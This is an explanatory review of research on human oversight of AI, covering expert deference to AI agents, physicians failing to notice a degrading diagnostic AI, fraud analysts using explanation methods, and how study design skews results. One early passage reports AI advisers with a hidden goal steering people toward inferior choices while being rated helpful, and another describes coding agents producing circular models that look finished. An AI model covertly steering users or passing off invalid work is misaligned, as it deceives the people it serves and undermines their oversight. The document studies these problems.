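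The agent may even have made the analyses better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports serious flaws in method or code in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI and 55 percent of those done without it. Median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes compared with 90. These results are encouraging, but the comparison group was just 11 people who had chosen not to use the AI and may have differed from the others in skill or care, so the results can't show how much the agent improved anyone's work.

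A board that hires an expert expects the report to reflect independent judgment, and it can't see that the agent settled most of the open choices. If the board then asks four more analysts who use the same agent, they may all agree. KIberblick reports that, in a separate check, an agent without an assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Five analysts who defer to that agent provide little more evidence than one, just as a large panel of raters can't average away a bias they all share. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry that this could also happen in AI safety research, where experts use AI agents to study AI.

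Deference becomes an error when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made ordinary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Some had an AI adviser with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. These advisers moved preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios, yet at least three quarters of the people they advised called them helpful.

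### Experts who checked more and finished less

The trial included only experts, so it can't show whether they are harder to lead than other people. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared experts and novices in a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. They used a survey of experience and confidence in data science to classify eight as experts and 12 as novices. The experts were all five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer.

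Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave applicants several days to complete it without AI. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions included this fact, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute for that information.

Left to itself, the agent tended to invent a substitute from the same columns it then used for prediction. For example, it might define employees as likely to leave if they work long hours and have few meetings, then "predict" this from their hours and meetings. The notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary, looks finished and can report over 90 percent accuracy, but the model contains no information about who will leave. Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 had this fault.

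| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which features their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Knew that the data didn't record who had left | 5 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Noticed that their own model was circular | 2 | 0 |

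The experts more often broke the task into parts, explored the data and questioned what the agent gave them. Four people both directed the method themselves and gave critical guidance when reviewing it, and all four were experts. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One expert handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result.

These comparisons are only suggestive because so few people took part. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 29-point gap in understanding is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could plausibly have produced it. The gap in validity is even smaller. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

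The trade-off between understanding and finishing is clearer. The seven participants who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30 percent complete on average, compared with 76 percent for the other 11 (p = .015). One expert data scientist understood everything but completed an eighth of the task, while two novice designers completed their notebooks but scored zero for understanding. The 30-minute limit must have made this trade-off worse, since someone with three days could explore the data and still finish. But overseers rarely get that long, and a manager who judged them by how much they delivered would reward those who had checked least.

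Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, likewise found that participants were about equally confident across tasks, although how often they detected hidden defects varied substantially. These participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't run the test that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. A log of how often an overseer opens files or runs tests would therefore make this oversight look better than it was.

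### Physicians with a failing AI

An overseer who can't catch every mistake might at least notice that a system has become unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested this with 48 physicians. An AI helped them classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

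The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

At the start, physicians would have done better by accepting every AI answer, because the AI was right 90 percent of the time and they were right 81 percent. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so physicians had to overrule it to answer correctly. They did so in more than half the cases, but most still didn't report that the system had deteriorated, so people can apparently reject repeated wrong answers from an AI without concluding that it is failing. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display in that block, so some mistakes may have come from confusing evidence rather than deference to the AI.

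Cognitive forcing, a proposed remedy in which people must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, showed no sign of a benefit here. In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI first. With only 48 physicians split between the two groups, that difference could be due to chance.

The same remedy did work for trainee teachers. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave 240 of them classroom scenarios, some with good AI advice and some with misleading advice. When the advice was misleading, those who had recorded their own judgment first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the right plan for the right reason. When the advice was good, recording a judgment first made no significant difference.

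The studies' tasks and participants differ too much to say why the results conflict. Answering first can help only if the first answer is good and the person sticks to it. In Anthropic's trial, people who had already taken a side kept it 40 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. Across all decisions, people went against the agent only 14 percent of the time, but those who commit early probably also hold stronger opinions, which may explain some of the difference.

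The trial tested physicians under artificial conditions. They worked on one skill in a laboratory, and few real AI systems fail as completely as theirs did. Also, 38 percent of them were still in training. The AI only helped with classification, so the trial is better evidence about whether physicians notice failure than about whether they resist arguments.

### Do experts at least catch more?

Experts make mistakes, but for many kinds of error they probably still catch more than lay people would. In the think-aloud study, only experts noticed that their models were circular. An Anthropic analysis of how people use Claude Code found that experts in the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings, and that subject knowledge mattered more than coding skill. This wasn't an experiment, so experts may also have chosen different tasks, but the finding makes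 sense, because someone who knows roughly how many patients a ward treats will notice a report that is out by a factor of ten.

Neither Anthropic's trial nor the physician trial contradicts this. Both show that experts can be poor overseers, but neither had a lay group, so lay people could still be worse. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial. But everyone in that trial had passed a test of causal inference, and 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the more and less experienced.

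Some evidence suggests that assistance can be more harmful when the person using it is more skilled. The Transmitter reports a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool. Six people are a small group, but the result is consistent with the earlier calculation about persuasion, in which the people who are most accurate alone can lose the most accuracy by deferring.

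Expertise probably helps least with choices like the ones in Anthropic's trial. An expert can recognize an impossible number, but there is no error to find in a choice between two defensible methods. An expert who carefully checks the agent's work for mistakes could therefore approve all four choices without considering any alternative.

So a hospital should prefer an expert to a layperson for overseeing the agent's report on false alarms, but it shouldn't assume that the expert's approval is strong evidence that the report is sound. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary listing what clinicians need besides competence: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The experts in the think-aloud study were short of time, and most of the physicians didn't know how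 unreliable their AI had become.

The hospital can also measure its overseers' performance by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they catch, as Neely suggests. If it plants 20 errors in a year's reports and the overseer finds five, it can estimate that the overseer catches about a quarter of such errors before signing off.

An organisation could use Anthropic's coin flip to measure deference on choices with no right answer, where planted errors can't. It would randomly vary which defensible option the agent favours in practice cases and see how far people's choices follow. The same test could compare explanations. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for every option or ask for the user's view first. If the 72-point effect fell to 20 points when the agent argued both sides, that format would leave more of the decision to the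 expert, regardless of how helpful participants said it was.

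## Matching the task as well as the person

A company that tests explanations on its own overseers has the right people but can still get misleading results, because people may work differently when a study changes the mix of cases, the consequences of mistakes or the choices open to them. Two studies of the same three fraud analysts reached very different conclusions for such reasons.

### Half the payments were fraudulent

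Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, set out to run an application-grounded evaluation, with real users, real data and a real task. An online retailer used a model to score each payment's risk of fraud. Analysts reviewed the payments the model was unsure about, and three of them, all experienced users of the system, took part in the study.

The analysts first judged payments from the data alone, such as the shipping address and the time since the customer's last purchase. In the second stage they also saw the model's score. In the third they saw the data, the score and an explanation that listed the six features that contributed most to the score. Features that raised suspicion appeared in red, and those that lowered it in green. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. All three used the same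 layout so that the analysts would respond to the content and not the design.

The explanations differed a lot in content. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 percent. LIME also repeated one feature in about 90 percent of its explanations.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest sales blocked | Average time |
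|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Jesus and colleagues report that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, by 5.5 to 8.7 points, but that this gain was not statistically significant. Pooling the three methods gives a gain of about 7 points with a standard error of about 4, so the gain may be real, but the evidence is weak.

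Even if the gain is real, it only partly made up for the accuracy lost to the score. Adding the score lowered accuracy by 11 points, to about chance, and no explanation brought it back to its level with the data alone.

These accuracies look very poor for professionals, partly because of the sample. The researchers had chosen payments so that half were fraudulent, but only about 15 percent of the payments these analysts usually review are. With the data alone, the analysts declined a quarter of the payments. In their usual work, declining that many could be more than enough to catch all the fraud, but here it meant they would miss at least half of it.

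### Back to the usual mix

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues returned to the same retailer, model and analysts, with payments the analysts hadn't seen. Several of the first study's authors took part. The paper wrongly describes the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but its other criticisms of the first study are fair.

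This time, 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent. Analysts could approve a payment, decline it, or, as they can at work, escalate a suspicious one to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300. The researchers changed the main measure from accuracy to Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions.

They added two kinds of fake explanation as placebos. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed features that couldn't matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address.

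| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

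(TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, which the first study also used. Everyone in the last five rows also saw the data and the score.)

None of the real explanation methods significantly improved regret, accuracy or the share of payments escalated compared with the score alone. Two of them slowed the analysts down, TreeSHAP by about 16 seconds a payment (p = .01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 (p = .03). The retailer judges its analysts partly on speed, so on this evidence it would have been better off without the explanations.

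The score, on the other hand, now looked useful. It raised accuracy by nearly 6 points (p = .03), after lowering it by 11 in the first study, and cut the average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, each of which the researchers counted as ten minutes of a senior analyst's time. Analysts escalated 5.9 percent of payments with the data alone and 2.2 percent with the score. The researchers could not have found this difference if analysts had been able only to approve or decline payments.

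### Counting money instead of mistakes

LIME has the highest accuracy in that table and also the worst regret. An analyst who approved every payment would have had a higher accuracy, 85 percent, but caught no fraud.

Percent Dollar Regret avoids this by giving each mistake a cost in proportion to the size of the payment. Write v for a payment's value. An honest sale is worth v now plus an expected 3v in later purchases, so 4v in total. If an analyst blocks it, the retailer has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the later purchases, which costs 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v. If an analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the retailer refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays a fee. It may also attract more fraud or a penalty from the card processor. The researchers put the total cost at 3v. (The paper prints this weight as −3, but the formula only makes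 sense if it counts as a cost of 3.) Declining a fraudulent payment neither earns nor loses anything. Then

regret = (0.8 × value of honest sales blocked + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all honest sales).

Two analysts review the same ten payments of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. The eight honest sales are worth 8 × $400 = $3,200. The cautious analyst stops both frauds but also blocks two honest sales. This analyst is 80 percent accurate and loses 2 × $80 = $160, a regret of 5 percent. The more relaxed analyst approves every honest sale but lets one fraud through. This analyst is 90 percent accurate but loses $300, nearly twice as much, for a regret of 9.4 percent.

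Under these weights, approving a payment that has a probability p of being fraudulent costs 3pv on average, and declining it costs 0.8(1 − p)v. Declining is cheaper when p is above 0.8/3.8, or about 21 percent. An analyst who wanted to maximise accuracy would decline only when fraud was more likely than not. So an explanation that leads analysts to approve payments they mildly suspect can raise accuracy but lose money, which may be what happened with LIME. Analysts blocked fewer honest sales with LIME than with the score alone (8 percent instead of 12), but they also caught less fraud.

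The weights are debatable because the researchers chose them after the experiment, based on the data and conversations with the analysts, though they report that other reasonable values gave much the same results. The measure also counts only the retailer's money, so when a customer's card fails at the checkout, it includes any lost sales but not the effect on the customer.

Applying the same ideas to the first study's decisions shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring. The last two columns below are calculated from that study's published error rates, assuming that all payments have the same value and that analysts would make each kind of mistake at the same rate whatever the mix of payments.

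| First study | Accuracy, half fraudulent | Accuracy, 15% fraudulent | Regret, 15% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

Data alone ranks first in one column, fourth in the next, and practically ties with LIME and SHAP in the last. The rankings differ because each column weights the kinds of mistake differently, even though the underlying decisions are the same.

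But the explanations still beat the score alone in every column, so the new scoring alone doesn't explain why their advantage disappeared in the second study. Either the analysts behaved differently there, or chance made the explanations look better than they were in the first study. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the mix, the available actions and the sample size together, so their study can't separate these causes.

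### Surer, but no better

After each decision, the analysts said how confident they were. They were sure of 12 percent of their decisions with the data alone and 24 percent with the score. With the real explanations, the share was more than 10 points higher than with the score (p < .001). Their regret was no lower than with the score alone, so confidence again rose without a rise in accuracy, this time among professionals doing something close to their own job.

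The fake explanations didn't have this effect. Analysts who saw them were about as confident as with the score alone, and rated the available information much worse, even though they had the same data and score. They could evidently tell that the last two digits of an internet address were no reason to suspect anyone. Yet their regret with the two fakes was 9.0 and 9.7 percent, no worse than with the real explanations. The real methods would have scored well above the fakes on a questionnaire, but the retailer would have made no more money by using them.

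In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, instead of getting a list of six features. They also wanted the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details were easier to find.

### Three analysts, one order

The study has serious limits, some of them unavoidable. The system had only three analysts, so the researchers randomly assigned payments, rather than people, to conditions. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the three analysts confirmed the findings about speed, but it can't show whether a fourth would have responded the same way.

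All three analysts went through the conditions in the same order: the data, the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the fakes. They may therefore have been slow with TreeSHAP because explanations were new to them, and the fakes may have done little harm because they had learned to ignore the panel. Practice could also have raised their confidence, but it can't fully explain the rise, because confidence dropped again when they reached the fakes.

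The failure to find a benefit is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only 15 percent of payments were fraudulent, so each condition had about 75 of them, and these account for most of the regret. Analysts caught 49 percent of fraud with the score alone and about 39 percent with the three real methods combined. A 10-point drop would matter to any retailer, but its standard error is nearly 7 points, so the explanations could have done considerable harm, none, or even a little good. The evidence that the explanations slowed analysts down is stronger.

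Even this experiment differed from the analysts' real job. The payments were old, and nobody told the analysts how they were doing, although they said in the interviews that learning from feedback was an important part of their normal work.

### A different mix makes different readers

Evidence from medicine suggests that how often people make each kind of mistake depends on the mix of cases they see. The recalculated table is based on the assumption that analysts' error rates would stay the same when the mix changed.

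Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, compared two readings of 758 mammograms from routine screening in Sweden, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists in the original programme, where cancer is rare, had caught 61 percent of these cancers and cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. Three other radiologists then read the same images as one batch, without being told the proportion of cancers. They caught 81 percent of the cancers but cleared only 67 percent of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the batch and became more willing to flag it.

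The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people, and those in the study had no earlier images or notes about symptoms. Still, the shift is huge, and it complicates any conclusion about AI. When the study radiologists reread the mammograms with an AI's help, they caught 75 percent of the cancers and cleared 86 percent of the healthy women. The AI seems to have led them to miss 23 more cancers. But its threshold came from ordinary screening, so it may simply have moved readers who were unusually quick to flag cancer back towards their everyday habits. Radiologists who already had those habits might not have missed any more cancers with the AI.

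The effect also occurs in the opposite direction, and a larger panel doesn't necessarily fix it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies the more common judgment, and most judgments of these cells were wrong.

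Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the images with feedback from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images without feedback, where the share stayed at 20 percent. A study's practice round can therefore change its results, even if the main test has a realistic mix of cases.

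Researchers have a good reason to add extra positive cases. In the pneumonia example with five sick patients per 100 alerts, a radiologist would have to read 2,000 X-rays to see 100 cases of pneumonia. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* defends the practice by arguing that differences between the arms of its experiment were still valid because every arm had the same mix of cases.

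That defence works for each error rate separately, provided that the mix doesn't change how people respond to the AI, but it doesn't work for overall accuracy. Every condition in the first fraud study had roughly the same mix, and the order of the conditions still changed when the errors were given realistic weights. Researchers who can't use a natural mix should at least report misses and false alarms separately, so that others can reweight them. The breast screening study did provide reweighted figures.

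### Guessing what the AI will decide

A study can also change the task. For example, asking people to predict a model's output directs their attention to the explanation, which they can ignore at work.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals. The question was always whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. In one experiment, 183 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw the true fat content and predicted what an AI would answer. In the other, 102 workers answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 75 percent of the time.

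One style of explanation showed four similar plates for which the AI had the fat content, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who got explanations saw both styles.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this style | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision: preferred this style | 37% | 63% |
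| Making the decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the prediction task did not indicate that one style would help people catch more of the AI's errors. People preferred one style in that task and the other when they had to make the decision themselves. Those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer errors with them (p = .01). A designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the wrong style for oversight.

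Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People found the ingredient lists harder work. Those predicting the AI's answer had to do that work and disliked it, while those making decisions could skip it and accept the recommendation. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments didn't test it. The two experiments also differed in pay, with $2 for about seven minutes of predicting and $5 for about ten minutes of deciding. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

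In an extra study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Surprisingly, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each choice probably made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The professionals who thought aloud while using a coding agent may also have checked its work more carefully than they would at their desks.

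These participants were crowdworkers or, in the extra study, mainly graduate students. They are a fair sample of a nutrition app's future users, so the problem was entirely with the task and the questions.

### What a match has to cover

A study can differ from deployment in at least six ways.

| Component | What should match | For the fraud analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Training, experience and familiarity with the system | The three people who already used it |
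| Task | The decision people make at work, with the same information | Judging payments, not predicting the score |
| Case mix | How common each kind of case is, including the model's errors | 15 percent fraud among payments for review |
| Costs | What each kind of mistake costs | 3 times the value for a missed fraud, 0.8 times for a blocked sale |
| Time | Pace, workload and interruptions | Speed counts as well as correctness |
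| Available actions | Everything the overseer is able to do | Approve, decline or escalate |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the AI itself as another possible mismatch, since a study may use a different version or configuration from the one people will work with. It also warns about experimental interfaces with no distractions, deadlines or colleagues.

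Mismatches are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, found that about half listed as a limitation that they used laypeople, or tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise or stakes. A third simulated the AI. The problem persists in fraud research. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses 60 synthetic cases, half of them fraudulent, to test an AI agent that investigates payments, and involves no human analysts. But it does warn against treating the resulting accuracies as estimates of performance in deployment.

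Costs are probably the easiest component to overlook. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, people with no stake in a task, such as crowdworkers asked to decide on college admissions, put in less effort. Researchers often pay bonuses to make up for this, but *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that few studies discuss how the payments might affect the results. A flat bonus for each right answer rewards accuracy, which was the wrong target in the fraud example. To match the ratio of the retailer's costs, a study could instead deduct 3.75 times as much for missing a fraud as for blocking an honest sale of the same value.

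Researchers can settle most of this before they recruit anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes that they specify the unknown fact that the decision depends on, the information people will have, the actions they can take and the value of each outcome. They can then estimate how much an explanation could improve on the decisions people make without one. The method predicts that explanations would barely help in an earlier experiment on judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and they didn't help. It finds a larger potential benefit in a task about detecting deception, where explanations did improve decisions. The retailer could run the same check with a short pilot in which analysts see only the data and the score, before using their time to compare explanation methods.

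## Do different raters rank explanation methods differently?

The retailer's three fraud analysts can't spend weeks comparing a dozen explanation methods, but crowdworkers could narrow the list for them. This would work even if the crowdworkers scored every method higher than the analysts would, as long as they ranked the methods in the same order.

### Higher scores or a different order

Suppose radiologists, crowdworkers and students all score the same two explanation methods for the pneumonia model out of 5. (The numbers are invented.)

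| | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Crowdworkers | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Students | 4.1 | 4.3 | −0.2 |

The crowdworkers and the students both rate more generously than the radiologists. A hospital that asked only the crowdworkers would still choose A, the method its radiologists prefer, but one that asked only the students would choose B. A rank reversal like this does much more harm than a general difference in generosity.

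Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which a stand-in keeps the order. They wrote it for language models that replace human raters, but the algebra works for any stand-in. Let H(A) be the average score that method A gets from the people whose judgment counts, and S(A) the average it gets from the stand-in. The stand-in's error on A is e(A) = S(A) − H(A), and likewise for B. Then

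S(A) − S(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

Any error that A and B share cancels out. The order therefore survives if the errors differ by less than the true gap:

|e(A) − e(B)| < |H(A) − H(B)|.

The crowdworkers overrate A by 0.5 and B by 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.5 gap between the radiologists' ratings of A and B, so the crowdworkers still rank A above B. The students overrate A by 0.2 and B by 0.9. That difference of 0.7 is larger than the radiologists' gap, so the students rank B above A.

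A stand-in can fail the condition and still rank the methods correctly. If patients gave A 4.8 and B 3.5, their errors would differ by 0.8 in A's favour, so they would only exaggerate the radiologists' preference for A.

The hospital can't check the condition without collecting scores from radiologists, which it hoped to avoid. But the condition does show that relying on stand-ins is riskier when the two formats are closely matched or when the stand-ins have a particular reason to like one of them. For example, raters who like long explanations will inflate the score of a written rationale but not that of a heat map. General politeness is less likely to change the ranking because it inflates both scores.

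"Error" here only means a departure from the radiologists' scores, which may themselves put the methods in the wrong order for faithfulness.

### How many raters a reversal takes

Reversals are hard to detect in small studies. Suppose N people each score one explanation, with equal numbers of experts and lay raters seeing method A and method B. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores. To find out which method does better overall, researchers compare two groups of N/2 people, and the standard error of the difference is

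√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To find out whether experts and lay raters differ in how much they prefer A, researchers need the interaction, which is the experts' gap minus the lay raters' gap. That involves four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall difference between methods. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an overall difference of the same size. If the interaction is only half as large, it takes 16 times as many. Having everyone score both methods cancels out each person's strictness, so the study needs far fewer raters, but the interaction's standard error is still twice that of the overall difference.

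A significant interaction isn't enough to show a reversal, either. In the example, the gap between the methods' scores is smaller for crowdworkers than for radiologists, which is an interaction, but both groups prefer the same method. To show that students reverse the order, researchers would have to show that radiologists prefer A and, separately, that students prefer B. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each person rates one explanation, researchers would need about 126 radiologists and 785 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting each preference.

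Extra lay raters can't make up for a shortage of experts. Suppose ten experts score both methods on a five-point scale, and their individual preferences for A over B have a standard deviation of 1 point. The experts' average preference then has a standard error of 0.32. Even if the researchers knew the crowd's average preference exactly, it would have to differ from the experts' by about 0.9 points, a huge difference on this scale, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Many studies of clinicians are about this size, so their failure to find a reversal is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

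### Studies with more than one kind of rater

Few studies have two groups of raters judge the same set of explanation methods. *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) did this with experts and lay users, using visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions. The two groups differed strongly in how well they understood the explanations. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed significantly worse with them, so a designer who followed their preference would have picked the wrong format even for lay users.

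The clearest reversal so far is the one in Han and colleagues' butterfly task, although those participants were judging models, not explanation methods.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) compared five infectious disease doctors with five emergency doctors at a hospital in Pavia. The doctors judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each doctor saw ten real cases with three explanations. The first was a SHAP list. The second came from AraucanaXAI, which grows a small decision tree around the patient's case and presents the path through it as if-then rules. The third came from a Bayesian network, a separate model whose web of probabilities is supposed to be readable on its own.

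SHAP came first in both specialties. The infectious-disease doctors chose it as the most suitable method in 72 percent of cases. The emergency doctors chose it in 44 percent and the decision tree in 36 percent. One emergency doctor who thought aloud during the task liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. This could plausibly explain a difference between the specialties, and in a larger study emergency doctors might rank the tree above SHAP.

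The numbers can't support much more than that. The tree's 36 percent represents 18 choices, and one doctor who always chose it would account for ten of them. Bergomi and colleagues also report that the specialties differed in how understandable they found the Bayesian network (p < .001), based on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups. Ten people can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so with one score per doctor the test can't produce a two-sided p-value below about .008. The analysis must have treated each doctor's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

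The doctors' favourite method may not have helped them either. They agreed with 86 percent of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions conflicted with the hospital's decisions. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72 percent of the incorrect ones. They judged each prediction after seeing all three explanations, so the study can't show which one, if any, persuaded them.

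A difference in generosity is easier to find. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built two chat assistants that answer questions about the inner parts of a neural network. One covered a network that generates faces and the other a network that classifies photographs. Nine people rated each assistant on seven qualities, including usefulness and trustworthiness. These are their average scores out of 5:

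| | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant for the face generator | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Assistant for the photo classifier | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Experts rated both assistants lower than the other groups did on all seven qualities. The ranking of the assistants also reversed, with beginners rating the photo assistant higher than the other assistant and the other groups rating it lower. But the experts' scores for the two assistants differed by only a hundredth of a point, and each group contained only a few people, so this reversal is too weak a basis for choosing between them. One or two harsh raters could also explain the experts' lower scores.

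Agreement between these raters was close to zero, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.021 for one assistant and −0.009 for the other. The difference in strictness can't be the whole explanation, although Chouman and colleagues blame it and say that the raters agreed about relative quality. They report Kendall's W, which measures how far people agree on an order regardless of how strict they are, as 0.260 for the face assistant and 0.083 for the photo assistant. For m raters, the average rank correlation between two of them is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which gives 0.17 and −0.03. The raters therefore barely agreed, or didn't agree at all, on which qualities each assistant was better at.

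The evidence that experts and crowds produce different rankings is stronger for other kinds of computer-generated text. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators judge leading systems from a machine translation competition. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. They also saw the whole document and marked individual errors, so a better procedure may partly explain the different ranking. On SummEval, the news-summary benchmark, the crowd's scores hardly distinguished between systems.

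Translations are probably hard for a crowd to judge, because an inaccurate translation can read well to someone who isn't checking it closely against the original. Inaccurate written rationales can mislead readers in the same way.

### What clinicians say they prefer

Without direct tests, we can only compare separate studies of experts and lay people, which is weaker evidence. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands. Those asked about types of explanation tended to prefer feature-importance scores to counterfactuals and if-then rules. Lay people seem to do well with counterfactuals. In an experiment by Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024), described by Kenny and colleagues, people learned to predict whether someone's blood alcohol was over a limit. Those who studied counterfactuals then got 63.6 percent of new cases right, compared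 with 61.4 percent for those who studied causal explanations and 59.0 percent for those given neither.

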